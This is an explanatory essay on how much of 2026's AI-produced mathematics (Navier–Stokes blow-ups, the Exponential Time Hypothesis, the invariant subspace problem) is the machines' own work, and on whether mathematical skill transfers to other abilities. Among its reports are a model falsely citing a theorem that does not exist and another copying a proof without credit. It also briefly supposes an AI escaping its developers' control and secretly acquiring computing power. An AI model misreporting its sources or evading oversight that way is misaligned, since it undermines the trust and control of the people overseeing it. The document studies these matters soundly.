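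If the drafts were in the training data, the model could have learned a lot about fluids from them, and they could have made the forced versions look promising. They couldn't have given it a proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations, because Alpöge and Buckmaster didn't have one. The rumour that started OpenAI's effort was false in this respect, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars trying to match a solution that did not exist.

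The two methods also seem to differ in an important way. Tao says that in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, the fine ripples barely affect the coarser flow beneath them. OpenAI's pulses are meant to affect the coarser flow, because their momentum cancels the imbalance. Both methods use a large flow to amplify small waves, but OpenAI could have found that idea in older published work. The choice of a forced version also has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI says it sent agents to work on all four versions.

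Even so, Quanta Magazine considers it clear that both teams owe an intellectual debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Fefferman called the two men the heroes of the story. OpenAI mentions neither of them in its discussion of earlier work. The agents could read the internet, and the pair's papers were on it. Most likely, people had shown that forcing was a serious approach, and the model then worked out its own way of using it. If private drafts did help the model, the result would be somewhat weaker evidence of its originality, but still strong evidence that it could do mathematics that its best-placed human rivals had not yet done.

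### Doing without the force

Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute said in *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its evaluation process was deliberately unhurried. Many specialists were less satisfied. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most of them think of the problem without an external force. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him. Córdoba rejected the idea that forces were artificial, since every known fluid is under some outside force.

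Howlett wrote that the model had, in a sense, found and exploited a loophole. The model did very well at the task it received, but it didn't have to notice the loophole. Fefferman had written version C into the problem in 2000, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been pursuing forced blow-ups for years, and OpenAI's staff had told some of the agents to work on C. Finding a reading of the rules that nobody else had considered would have borne directly on whether AI can outsmart people, because it is a good way to beat them.

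The force in OpenAI's proof is also very special. On September 17, three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up disappears without the force, so no refinement of this method can settle the unforced problem. This seems to be the result that Lei and Ren attribute to Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol, which rules out blow-up in a class of similar flows when the force is analytic in space. Being analytic is a stricter condition than being smooth. A smooth force can be zero in one region and rise gently in the next, whereas the values of an analytic force in any small region determine its values everywhere. A zero force and a constant force such as gravity are both analytic.

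*Density of Forces Producing Navier--Stokes Blowup* (2026) uses OpenAI's theorem to show that a force that causes a blow-up lies arbitrarily close to every smooth force, provided the distance between forces is measured in a sufficiently forgiving way. The proof takes any smooth flow, makes the fluid stand still in a small region, and inserts a shrunken copy of the blow-up there. This requires a change to the force, which can be made as small as one likes under that measure.

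Two months later, on November 20, the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the proof covers both open space and a periodic box. It therefore shows that versions A and B of the problem are false, and that C and D are true, since the force in them can be set to zero. With Matei Coiculescu, Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a readable proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without a force, which OpenAI's agents had shown in September.

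The method connects this result to those of 2025. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as one of the paths that experts expected to work. The proof starts with a very accurate approximate solution, built by computer, and shows that an exact one lies close to it. Mathematicians had known for decades that the simplest kind of self-similar blow-up, which looks the same at every level of zoom, is impossible for these equations under fairly general conditions. The new solution is *discretely* self-similar, meaning that it changes as one zooms in but returns to its original shape each time the magnification increases by a certain factor.

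The paper is 79 pages long, and the Lean version is about 600,000 lines. According to Faisal, the Lean proof assumes that the numerical solution exists, and the authors had not yet released the data behind that solution when they posted the paper. Lean checked the rest of the argument, from that assumption to the blow-up. The authors said they had published early because, after September, they couldn't risk waiting.

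Claude helped throughout, but two experts directed the work, one of whom had spent years on this kind of blow-up. The result is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's of what an AI system can do without expert guidance, although mathematicians wanted this theorem more. The version of the Navier–Stokes problem that a machine solved largely by itself, in September, includes a force. People and a machine solved the version without a force together in November, so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that a machine solved the real Navier–Stokes problem by itself.

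### Who supplied what

The table below divides the work among the people and systems that did it.

| Ingredient | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|
| The official problem, including the versions with a force | Charles Fefferman |
| Rescaled coordinates and precise numerical solutions for simpler equations | Earlier mathematicians, then Wang and colleagues with a purpose-built neural network |
| The programme of building a forced blow-up from ever finer layers | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, without AI |
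| A smooth force for the Boussinesq and Euler equations | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with Claude and Codex |
| The decision to attack the Millennium problems in September | OpenAI's staff, after a rumour and strong results from a new model |
| The first blow-up of the Euler equations without a force | Nearly 100 OpenAI agents |
| The choice to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and the exchange of ideas between groups | OpenAI's staff, using Codex to collect the agents' ideas |
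| The shrinking column and the pulses around it | About 10,000 OpenAI agents, drawing on published work about waves and oscillations |
| The Lean version of OpenAI's proof | GPT-6 Astra |
| A readable version of the column and its surrounding flow | Lei and Ren |
| The blow-up of Navier–Stokes without a force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with Claude, along a path that experts had expected |

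## How much of a result is the machine's own work

To judge how much each contribution to the Navier–Stokes results mattered, we can take each human contribution in turn and ask what would have happened without it. This is more useful than assigning percentages, because the contributions depend on each other. If two people carry a piano upstairs and neither could lift it alone, it makes no sense to say that one of them did 60% of the carrying.

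### Five kinds of human help

| Human contribution | What to ask about it |
|---|---|
| Earlier ideas | How far was it from the published work to the solution? |
| Choice of problem | Did someone pick the problem because it looked ready to fall, or did it come from a long list? |
| Prompts and steering | Would a standard prompt have worked, or did an expert suggest an approach? |
| Selection among attempts | How many other attempts were there, and who recognised the good one? |
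| Checking | Did a person only confirm the proof, or also find and repair mistakes? |

A person's help in selecting a proof is easy to overlook. If a model writes 1,024 different proofs and a mathematician picks out the only correct one, that choice counts as a ten-bit hint on Timothy Gowers's measure. If Lean picks out the correct proof instead, nobody has given the model a hint. Checking can also hide some help. Someone who finds a gap and tells the model where it is has done part of the work, but approving a correct proof only makes us more confident in it.

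How much each kind of help should count depends on why we are asking. A prize committee has to care about earlier ideas because it wants to reward whoever had them. Those ideas matter less for judging whether AI systems could outsmart people, since a system working against people could read the same papers. Human steering, selection and repairs matter more, because people would be unlikely to give such help to a system working against them.

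### Scales of autonomy

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades scientific work from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. Most mathematical results fall into four of these levels.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries out calculations or searches on request | Everything else |
| 2 | Combines several tasks and may propose hypotheses | Much of the selecting, passing on of information and approving |
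| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments, and learns from the results | Fix the question in advance |
| 4 | Also poses its own subsidiary questions and writes up its conclusions | Define a broad field |

In mathematics, attempts at a proof take the place of experiments. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers asked Aletheia, a Google system, to calculate eigenweights, numbers that arise in arithmetic geometry, for a whole family of cases. Aletheia noticed a connection with representation theory, a different branch of algebra, and produced all the mathematics in the resulting paper without human intervention. Its work is at least level 3, but it may not be level 4, because the researchers had set a specific task.

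Much of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis belongs at level 2, because Levent Alpöge guided Claude's search from a simpler setting. The work may have moved towards level 3 near the end, when Claude far outpaced him.

The scale therefore ranks a little-known calculation above the most famous proof of the year. This is reasonable because the scale measures only autonomy, and a system can be autonomous without being intelligent. A thermostat, for example, can run for years without supervision. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability, the importance of the discovery and the number of agents involved.

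A single level may also not describe a whole project. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) proposes five levels for research in mathematics and machine learning, and notes that one project may use different levels for different tasks. For example, OpenAI's agents built the Navier–Stokes blow-up largely by themselves, but staff chose which problem the agents should concentrate on.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes AI tools that can do *some* research tasks in *some* fields, at *some* expense, with *some* human supervision, at *some* success rate and at *some* level of quality. Specifying each "some" is more useful than giving a single number. An announcement that an AI has solved a problem usually includes the task and the field, but what we can infer about the system depends on the other four details.

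### What a skilled person could have done

Human mathematicians build on earlier work too. Daniel Litt told Scientific American in February, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." It would be unfair to dismiss an AI's proof for using known theorems, since we don't dismiss people's proofs for that. A fairer test is to compare the AI's result with what a skilled person would have achieved with the same literature.

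We should also judge human steering by the same standard for models as for people. A supervisor typically gives a doctoral student a problem and a reading list, meets the student regularly, and points out gaps in the argument. We still say that the student proved the theorem. If most of OpenAI's October results really came from a single prompt to a single agent, the model had less help with them than most doctoral students get.

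For a famous open problem, we already know roughly what skilled people could do with the literature, because many of them tried. Willison (2026) quotes a comment by Jake Boggan, who had spent "thousands of hours" on one of the problems in the October release and believed for a few days last summer that he had solved it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), another mathematician, Xiaolei Wu, recalls often using ChatGPT to try to settle a well-known question about an infinite group called Thompson's group *F*. He got nowhere, and then found the answer in OpenAI's release. An expert with a weaker model had failed where a stronger model succeeded. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the improvement in the model mattered more than expert guidance.

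Everyone has access to the same published literature, but no one can read more than a small part of it. If five specialists from different fields could have solved a problem in a month by working together, then a model that solves it has shown breadth more than depth. That breadth still matters, because such specialists are almost never brought together.

### First Proof

A group of 11 mathematicians set up First Proof to measure what AI systems can do "on their own, without an expert in the loop" (*First Proof*, 2026). On February 5 they published ten questions from their own research. They had already proved each answer in at most five pages and kept the proofs off the internet, except for an encrypted copy. For a week, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, but the rules forbade human mathematical input. The design comes close to the fair test, because at least one skilled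 person had solved each problem using the existing literature.

When the organisers themselves tried the problems on AI systems, they got confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. For another problem, an old copy of Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof, but the systems still couldn't fill in the gaps.

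OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. Its chief scientist first thought six attempts had a high chance of being correct. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that by March the company believed at least five were correct. But mathematicians had given OpenAI's models "expert feedback" during the week. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked in Scientific American how anyone could separate the human contribution from the AI's once people had taken part. There is no official score for February because the organisers did not grade the submissions or verify that the systems had worked alone.

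The organisers ran all the tests themselves for the second batch, which mathematicians graded at Harvard in June. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that they gave the four systems the problems with a 24-hour limit and no further interaction. The referees did not know which system had written which answer. Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system, although none of the AI models the authors had tried on them beforehand had solved any. The selection of problems can therefore also make AI look worse than it is, if people discard the problems it solves easily.

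The referees' reports show how much the human share of a result can vary even when nobody intervenes. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that Richard Schwartz, who set the problem, had published for a similar one. One followed his paper line by line in places and copied his labels without citing it. On a problem about randomly disturbed equations, one system found a new argument and proved an intermediate result stronger than the one in the human solution. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to quote a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove, but the paper it cited contained no such theorem.

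People had also helped in a less visible way. Academics had written three of the four systems as harnesses, programs that call a model many times and organise its work. The harness that found the new argument was built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro and cost $313 to run on that problem, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself cost $11 and failed. The extra computing could explain most of the difference in results, but the harness's designers had decided in advance how to use it. That is a kind of steering, though it needs no expert in the particular problem and works equally well on other problems.

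### The 372 results and the other 3,600 problems

By autumn the models were much stronger. *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 6 release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted. The release provides most of the information needed to fill in the template, though often only in the form of OpenAI's own figures.

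| | October release |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372, or about 9% of those attempted |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372, or about 6% of those attempted |
| Solved in special cases only | 27% of the 372 |
| With a complete Lean proof by October 10 | 42% of the 372 |
| Average computing per result | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro, very roughly $100 to $1,000 |
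| Proofs repaired by October 10 | 14 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn by October 10 | 3 of 722 |
| Results published with their prompts | 10 |

The percentages and the dollar estimate are from Leech and colleagues, who consider 14 repairs normal for mathematics at this level. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that all three withdrawals resulted from a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript whose construction the other two relied on. Other results in the release also depend on each other. For example, the model's answer to whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, relies on two other new results from the same day. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results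 could have issues". Xena later compared the Lean code with the papers' main theorems, which amounts to a partial audit.

Averages can also mislead because the most impressive results may not be typical of what one prompt can do. One of the most striking results was that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it used far more than three hours of computing.

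The nine in ten problems without a result matter because of the selective reporting that Terence Tao warned about in January. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving any given problem. If its developer tries 500 problems, the system has a better than 99% chance of solving at least one, and the developer can announce that AI has solved a famous problem. The developer of a system with a 50% chance on each problem could make the same announcement.

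OpenAI described its August results as "a selection of ten". The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2%. Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement. Without the lists of attempted problems, nobody can interpret either figure. Henry Wilton, whose field was among those most affected in October, complained that OpenAI had not shared how it chose problems or how often it failed. The total of 4,000 addressed only part of his complaint.

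The successes are still evidence of skill, even if they were selected from many attempts. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, we should expect about one of them to get all ten right by luck, but nobody produces a 62-page proof that way. The failures are therefore little evidence about whether the model can do serious mathematics. They do help us predict how its next attempt will go, which is what matters in a contest that allows only one. A system that succeeds once in ten attempts could be extraordinarily good and still lose most of those contests.

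Researchers can avoid selection by choosing problems at random. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly drew 200 conjectures, each from a different paper posted since February. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol. If it failed, they passed its attempt on to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and if that failed too, to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Fresh copies of the models checked these and 84% passed, or about 105 of the 200 conjectures, but no expert verified them.

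The success rate of one half on new conjectures, at about a dollar per attempt, is not directly comparable with the 9% rate, because nobody may have spent even an afternoon trying to refute some of these conjectures. The models that reviewed the counterexamples from the first two rounds classed about 60% of them as "off-the-shelf", meaning examples a specialist would try first. Some counterexamples depended on careless wording. The models refuted one conjecture with the trivial group, which has only one element, and another with a single-point graph, cases the conjectures were probably never meant to include. To interpret a high success rate, we therefore need to know how hard the problems were, just as we need to know how many problems the system failed to solve before judging its reliability from a famous success.

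### An old trick in new places

Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, sometimes uses what he calls a trick, replacing a manifold with an object from ergodic theory. A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does, and ergodic theory studies how systems behave on average over a long time. Sauer used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended their work in another paper. In October he found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, two problems he thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was "stunned".

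One could call this retrieval, because the trick and examples of its use were already in print. A model trained on nearly everything published can try every known trick on every known problem. If there are 10,000 tricks and 4,000 problems, there are 40 million pairs to try, which is far too many for a person but perhaps not for a company with a data centre.

However, this account makes the work sound easier than it is. One usually has to reformulate a problem before a trick applies, and it may take pages of work to find out whether the trick helps. OpenAI's average of three hours per result also leaves little time to try thousands of tricks on each problem. The model must have had some way of telling which ideas were worth pursuing. We would call that insight in a person, and Sauer himself began by remarking that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

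The problem that Schwartz set for First Proof closely resembled one he had already solved in print, so a system only had to find the right paper and adapt it. By contrast, Problems 207 and 335 apparently had no such resemblance to Sauer's papers or to each other. Sauer knew the trick better than almost anyone, so his surprise is some evidence that the connection was hard to see. But he wrote within two days of the release and may be less surprised now.

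The result about the zeta function raises the same issue on a larger scale. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But they also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a result "no one ever imagined would be proved" without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had access to all the earlier ideas, but the best of them had not expected those ideas to lead to this result. By the fair standard, the model deserves the credit for combining them.

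### Two results with little reported help

Later that month, two companies released refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had assumed in many other results. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which is like planning a party with 100 possible guests. Each of your friends makes three requests, such as "invite Omar", "don't invite Lena" and "invite Petra", and will be content if you grant at least one. The puzzle is to decide whether there is a guest list that keeps everyone content. There are 2^100 possible lists, or about 10^30, which is far too many to check one by one.

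Better methods existed, but for *n* guests even the best took roughly 2^(0.39*n*) steps, so the exponent was a fixed fraction of *n*. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this kind of growth. The new algorithms do, because their exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26 with a proof in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm ten days earlier with no human input.

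If so, nobody steered the model towards the central idea. We can't tell from the statement alone how many other problems Anthropic had tried, or how much people contributed to the rest of the paper. But two companies' models refuted the hypothesis, which makes it less likely that one brilliant adviser was behind the result. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So experts may have been able to refute the hypothesis themselves, and perhaps few had tried because they believed it.

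The invariant subspace problem is different, because people had worked on it directly for decades. A rotation of ordinary space moves nearly every line through the centre but leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. With complex numbers, every linear transformation of a space with finitely many dimensions, two or more, maps at least one line into itself. The problem was whether something similar holds in a separable Hilbert space, the most familiar kind of space with infinitely many dimensions. Does every bounded linear transformation map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space?

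On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, researchers at the company confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks. The researchers' reported role was checking, which doesn't reduce the model's share of the work. Earlier ideas may account for more here than in the other case. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such counterexamples in other infinite-dimensional spaces by the 1980s, so people knew what kind of object to look for, though they had failed to build one in Hilbert space. Because the paper is five pages, specialists can soon judge which steps are new, which is much harder with 17 million lines of Lean.

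### Names on the paper

Anthropic's paper lists its model, Claude, as author. OpenAI published its October papers under its own name, and Wilton objected that refusing to name authors implies that mathematics is no longer a human endeavour. Neither practice is much help in judging how much of the work humans did, because a company can put any name it likes on the same work.

Other complaints are about failing to credit people. Howlett's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct in August over its ten results. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford doesn't excuse the alleged failures but thinks such conduct is more common among mathematicians than they like to admit. He says people sometimes hear an idea in conversation, forget the conversation, and later "independently"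 rediscover it. He compares this to a language model that has the conversation in its training data.

The comparison is fair, and it shows why citations are poor evidence of how much a solver relied on others' work. A solution can rely heavily on a paper it doesn't cite, as did the proof that followed Schwartz's paper line by line. It may also cite a paper it doesn't use, or one the model added after finding the idea some other way. Comparing the solution with earlier papers, as the First Proof referees did, is a better way to judge what the model could do by itself than counting references.

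### Ten thousand agents

Most of the October results came from one agent each, but the Navier–Stokes proof took a swarm of about 10,000. Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), called the difference striking. If no single agent could have found the proof, it is not obvious whose ability the proof demonstrates.

One answer is that it demonstrates the ability of the whole swarm, which is the ability that counts. Aircraft companies can build airliners even though no engineer can build one alone, and a large firm can win a lawsuit against someone cleverer than each of its lawyers. The 10,000 agents were also all copies of one model, apart from an upgrade along the way. A company with a good enough model only needs to pay for more computing to add agents, whereas it would have to find and persuade 10,000 excellent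 mathematicians, and there may not be that many.

The opposite answer is that large numbers of agents can make up for a lack of ability. If 10,000 agents each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem and tried independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. This works only if someone or something can recognise a good answer among thousands of bad ones. Lean can do that for proofs, but there is nothing like it for plans against an opponent. Adding more participants also doesn't always help when they have to agree on one plan. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move.

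The agents in the Navier–Stokes swarm exchanged ideas and combined several of them in the final proof, so their success was not just luck across many separate attempts. But OpenAI's staff directed the effort, so some of the ability was theirs. Terence Tao hopes for "big mathematics", large collaborations in which people take the creative parts and AI does most of the technical grunt work, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Willison (2026). At OpenAI the roles were nearly reversed, with agents supplying the mathematical ideas and people doing the administration.

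The better answer depends on who would be doing the outsmarting. A company or government using AI against its rivals could pay for a swarm of agents and manage it, so the whole achievement is relevant to what it could do. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control would first have to obtain several million dollars' worth of computing and use it unnoticed for days, so the results from single agents are a better guide to what it could do.

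## Whether mathematical ability carries over to other tasks

Even a model that proves a famous theorem without help has shown only that it can do mathematics. To infer anything about its other abilities, we need to know how far mathematical skill carries over. People confuse two versions of that question. One is whether AI systems that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at other tasks. The other is whether training a system on mathematics makes it better at other tasks.

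Mathematical ability could predict a model's other abilities without improving them. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. You could therefore use a child's shoe size to make a useful guess about their reading. But buying the child bigger shoes wouldn't help, and the pattern would almost vanish among seven-year-olds. Similarly, a high mathematics score might show that a model is large and well trained, even if its mathematical ability contributes nothing to its other abilities.

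AI companies have worked especially hard on mathematics, so a model may prove theorems because its developers gave it an enormous amount of mathematical practice, rather than because it is a better model all round. General improvement would make its theorems a good sign of its other abilities, but practice would do so only if it carries over to other tasks.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that English schoolchildren who did well in one of classics, French, English and mathematics tended to do well in the others, and to be better at telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many kinds of mental tests. They summarise it with a general factor, a single number for each person that predicts their scores across all the tests as well as any single number can. It typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the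 differences between people on a given test.

Suppose we scale every test so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If the general factor accounts for half of the variation on each test, and the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two tests is 0.5. People who score 145 in mathematics will then average about 122 on another test, which is well above 100 but only half as far above it as their mathematics score. So it is not very surprising that Anna did the loan in her head but missed the oil leak.

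Psychologists still disagree about what produces the general factor. Health, genes and schooling affect many abilities at once, and some skills help people learn others. Practice in one school subject doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the 1920s Edward Thorndike compared the progress of thousands of American high-school pupils, partly to see whether subjects such as Latin and geometry trained the mind in general. He found that the choice of subjects made little difference. So a person's mathematical ability predicts their other abilities fairly well, even though training in mathematics seems to do little to improve them.

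Machines need not follow this pattern. Every mathematician spent years looking at things, talking and dealing with other people before learning any algebra, so we can assume that a professor of number theory can count the mugs on a table. But developers can train a model on any material, in any order and proportion. Besides, a general factor describes how abilities vary together within a particular group. If we added a thousand pocket calculators to a group of language models, the factor would become much weaker, because the calculators would score higher than most of the models at arithmetic and fail every other task.

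### Looking for the same factor in models

Language models do show a strong general factor. In 2023 David Ilić analysed 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. At that figure, a model that scored 145 in mathematics on the scale above would average about 138 on other tests. But each leaderboard used a fairly small set of text tests, and many of the 1,232 models were slightly altered copies of the same few originals.

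Other analyses found more than one factor. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, also in 2023, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and the basic ability to predict text) fitted the scores better than one. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one general factor explained about 80% of the variation among several dozen models and that three factors together explained about 97%. Their second factor mainly reflected performance in mathematics and programming. Models therefore differed in mathematics in ways that their general ability did not explain, which is a reason for caution about using mathematics as a proxy for everything else.

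The most widely used measure of general ability in models comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, such as one from 2022 and one from 2025. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If *α* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one that is one unit better scores 73%, and one that is two units better scores 88%. A computer then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. Two models with no test in common can still be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs, much as we can rank two tennis players who have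 never met by their results against shared opponents.

This is useful for measuring progress over time, but it is weak evidence that a general factor exists, because the formula allows each model only one number. A model that was superb at mathematics and hopeless with pictures would simply get a middling value of *C*. To see such a model's shape, we have to look at what the single number leaves unexplained. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, did this in late 2025. The largest remaining pattern separated models that were relatively good at carrying out long tasks on a computer from models that were relatively good at mathematics and vision, with Anthropic's Claude models at the first extreme. So among models of similar general ability, being better at mathematics went with being somewhat *worse* at practical work. (A year later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so these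 profiles can change quickly.)

Since 2019, developers have used more computing, more data and better methods with almost every generation of models. A 2026 model beats a 2020 model at algebra, translation, law exams and cooking advice, so these abilities appear to go together in a sample that includes both models, even if improving one ability doesn't improve the others. Ideally we would compare only models of the same size and date, but there are few of those at the frontier, and their developers all aim at the same popular benchmarks. Those benchmarks are also a poor sample of mental work, since people tend to build tests for whatever they can score.

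Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures by fitting different curves to past scores and checking which best predicted scores left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three: the general index, an index made only from mathematics benchmarks, and METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. Reasoning models seemed to be behind all three accelerations. METR's tasks are mostly software, so this is better evidence of a link between mathematics and programming than two overlapping test averages would be. But it doesn't show whether reasoning training improved the two separately or practice in one helped the other.

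Two things with a common cause can predict each other, even if neither affects the other. Shoe size predicts reading ability in a normal school because older children tend to have bigger feet and read better. The prediction would fail if someone gave some of the children larger shoes. Training a model unusually hard on mathematics is roughly similar, because it can raise the model's mathematical ability without raising its other abilities to match.

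### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

To find out whether practice in mathematics itself carries over, researchers have to change the training and keep everything else the same. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) began by surveying more than 20 models that did very well in mathematics and whose weights anyone can download. The survey tested them on other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The paper's Transferability Index compares a model's gain on these other tasks with its gain in mathematics. For example, if training raises a mathematics score from 40 to 60, a gain of 50%, and a programming score from 50 to 55, a gain of 10%, then a fifth of the improvement has carried over. The index is negative if the model gets worse at programming.

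Most of the models failed to carry their gains in mathematics over to other domains, though some succeeded. Because these models differed in many ways, a controlled experiment used copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, trained on mathematics alone. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions, and others learned by reinforcement from their own attempts. The copies trained by reinforcement improved in other domains too, while those trained by imitation often lost abilities they had started with.

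The paper also reports that imitation changed the models' internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement did. This makes sense because reinforcement adjusts what a model already does, while imitation makes it adopt someone else's way of writing, which may overwrite something useful.

This experiment gives some support to the view that the theorems are strong evidence, since AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach mathematics. But its model was small, with 14 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies can repeat the test on a system that proves famous theorems. The other tasks in the experiment also had answers that a program or another model could mark, so it doesn't show whether training on mathematics makes a model better at tasks like calming an angry customer.

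Another experiment from 2025 suggests that carry-over has limits. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in six domains, and tested each kind of training on the other five. The models improved fairly easily at mathematics, programming and science when they practised something else, but improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when they practised those tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to the first stage of training, in which models read so much mathematics, code and science that almost any later practice in reasoning can bring out what they have already learned.

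If that is right, carry-over depends more on how much the model has already learned about each task than on how similar the tasks are. It is unclear what this implies for skills such as bargaining and deception. Models have read an immense number of novels, trial transcripts and memoirs by swindlers, so they may have a lot of latent skill for training to bring out. But people seldom write down the small adjustments they make while watching someone's face, so a model can have learned little about them from text. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training a strong model on theorems alone and then measuring whether it negotiates better prices.

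### Very good on average, and still wrong about the mugs

Mathematical ability can also carry over unevenly. In August, days after OpenAI's ten results, Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the results extraordinarily impressive but doubted that models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. He reasoned that if they were, their much greater speed would already have produced a flood of results. He also said he expected his remarks to become outdated quickly. OpenAI released hundreds more results within two months, which weakens his argument somewhat, although the model still made no progress on most of the problems it tried.

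Outside mathematics, models have some much stranger gaps in ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the study put each question to the models several times to check whether they would be right *every* time.

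| How the authors scored the answers | The five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once over repeated tries | 100% |
| Right consistently, over repeated tries and all the variants in a group | 86% on average, from 80.5% to 92.4% |

The same consistency score was only 18.6% for one of the other models, even though it could answer almost every question given enough tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and letting the models think for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

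These percentages are lower than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. The test includes a question only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to a human reader. The best models' scores of 96% to 98% therefore show how much models had improved by November.

Two smaller tests support the distinction between pictures and text. *StateSight* (2026) compares models with 30 adults on puzzles about the arrangement of objects in an image. Misreading the picture was the most common cause of the models' mistakes, ahead of faulty reasoning about it. SimpleBench consists of more than 200 text questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and the SimpleBench team used to state on its site that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has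 now crossed that sentence out. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, but ordinary people's lead on trick questions in text has evidently gone or nearly gone.

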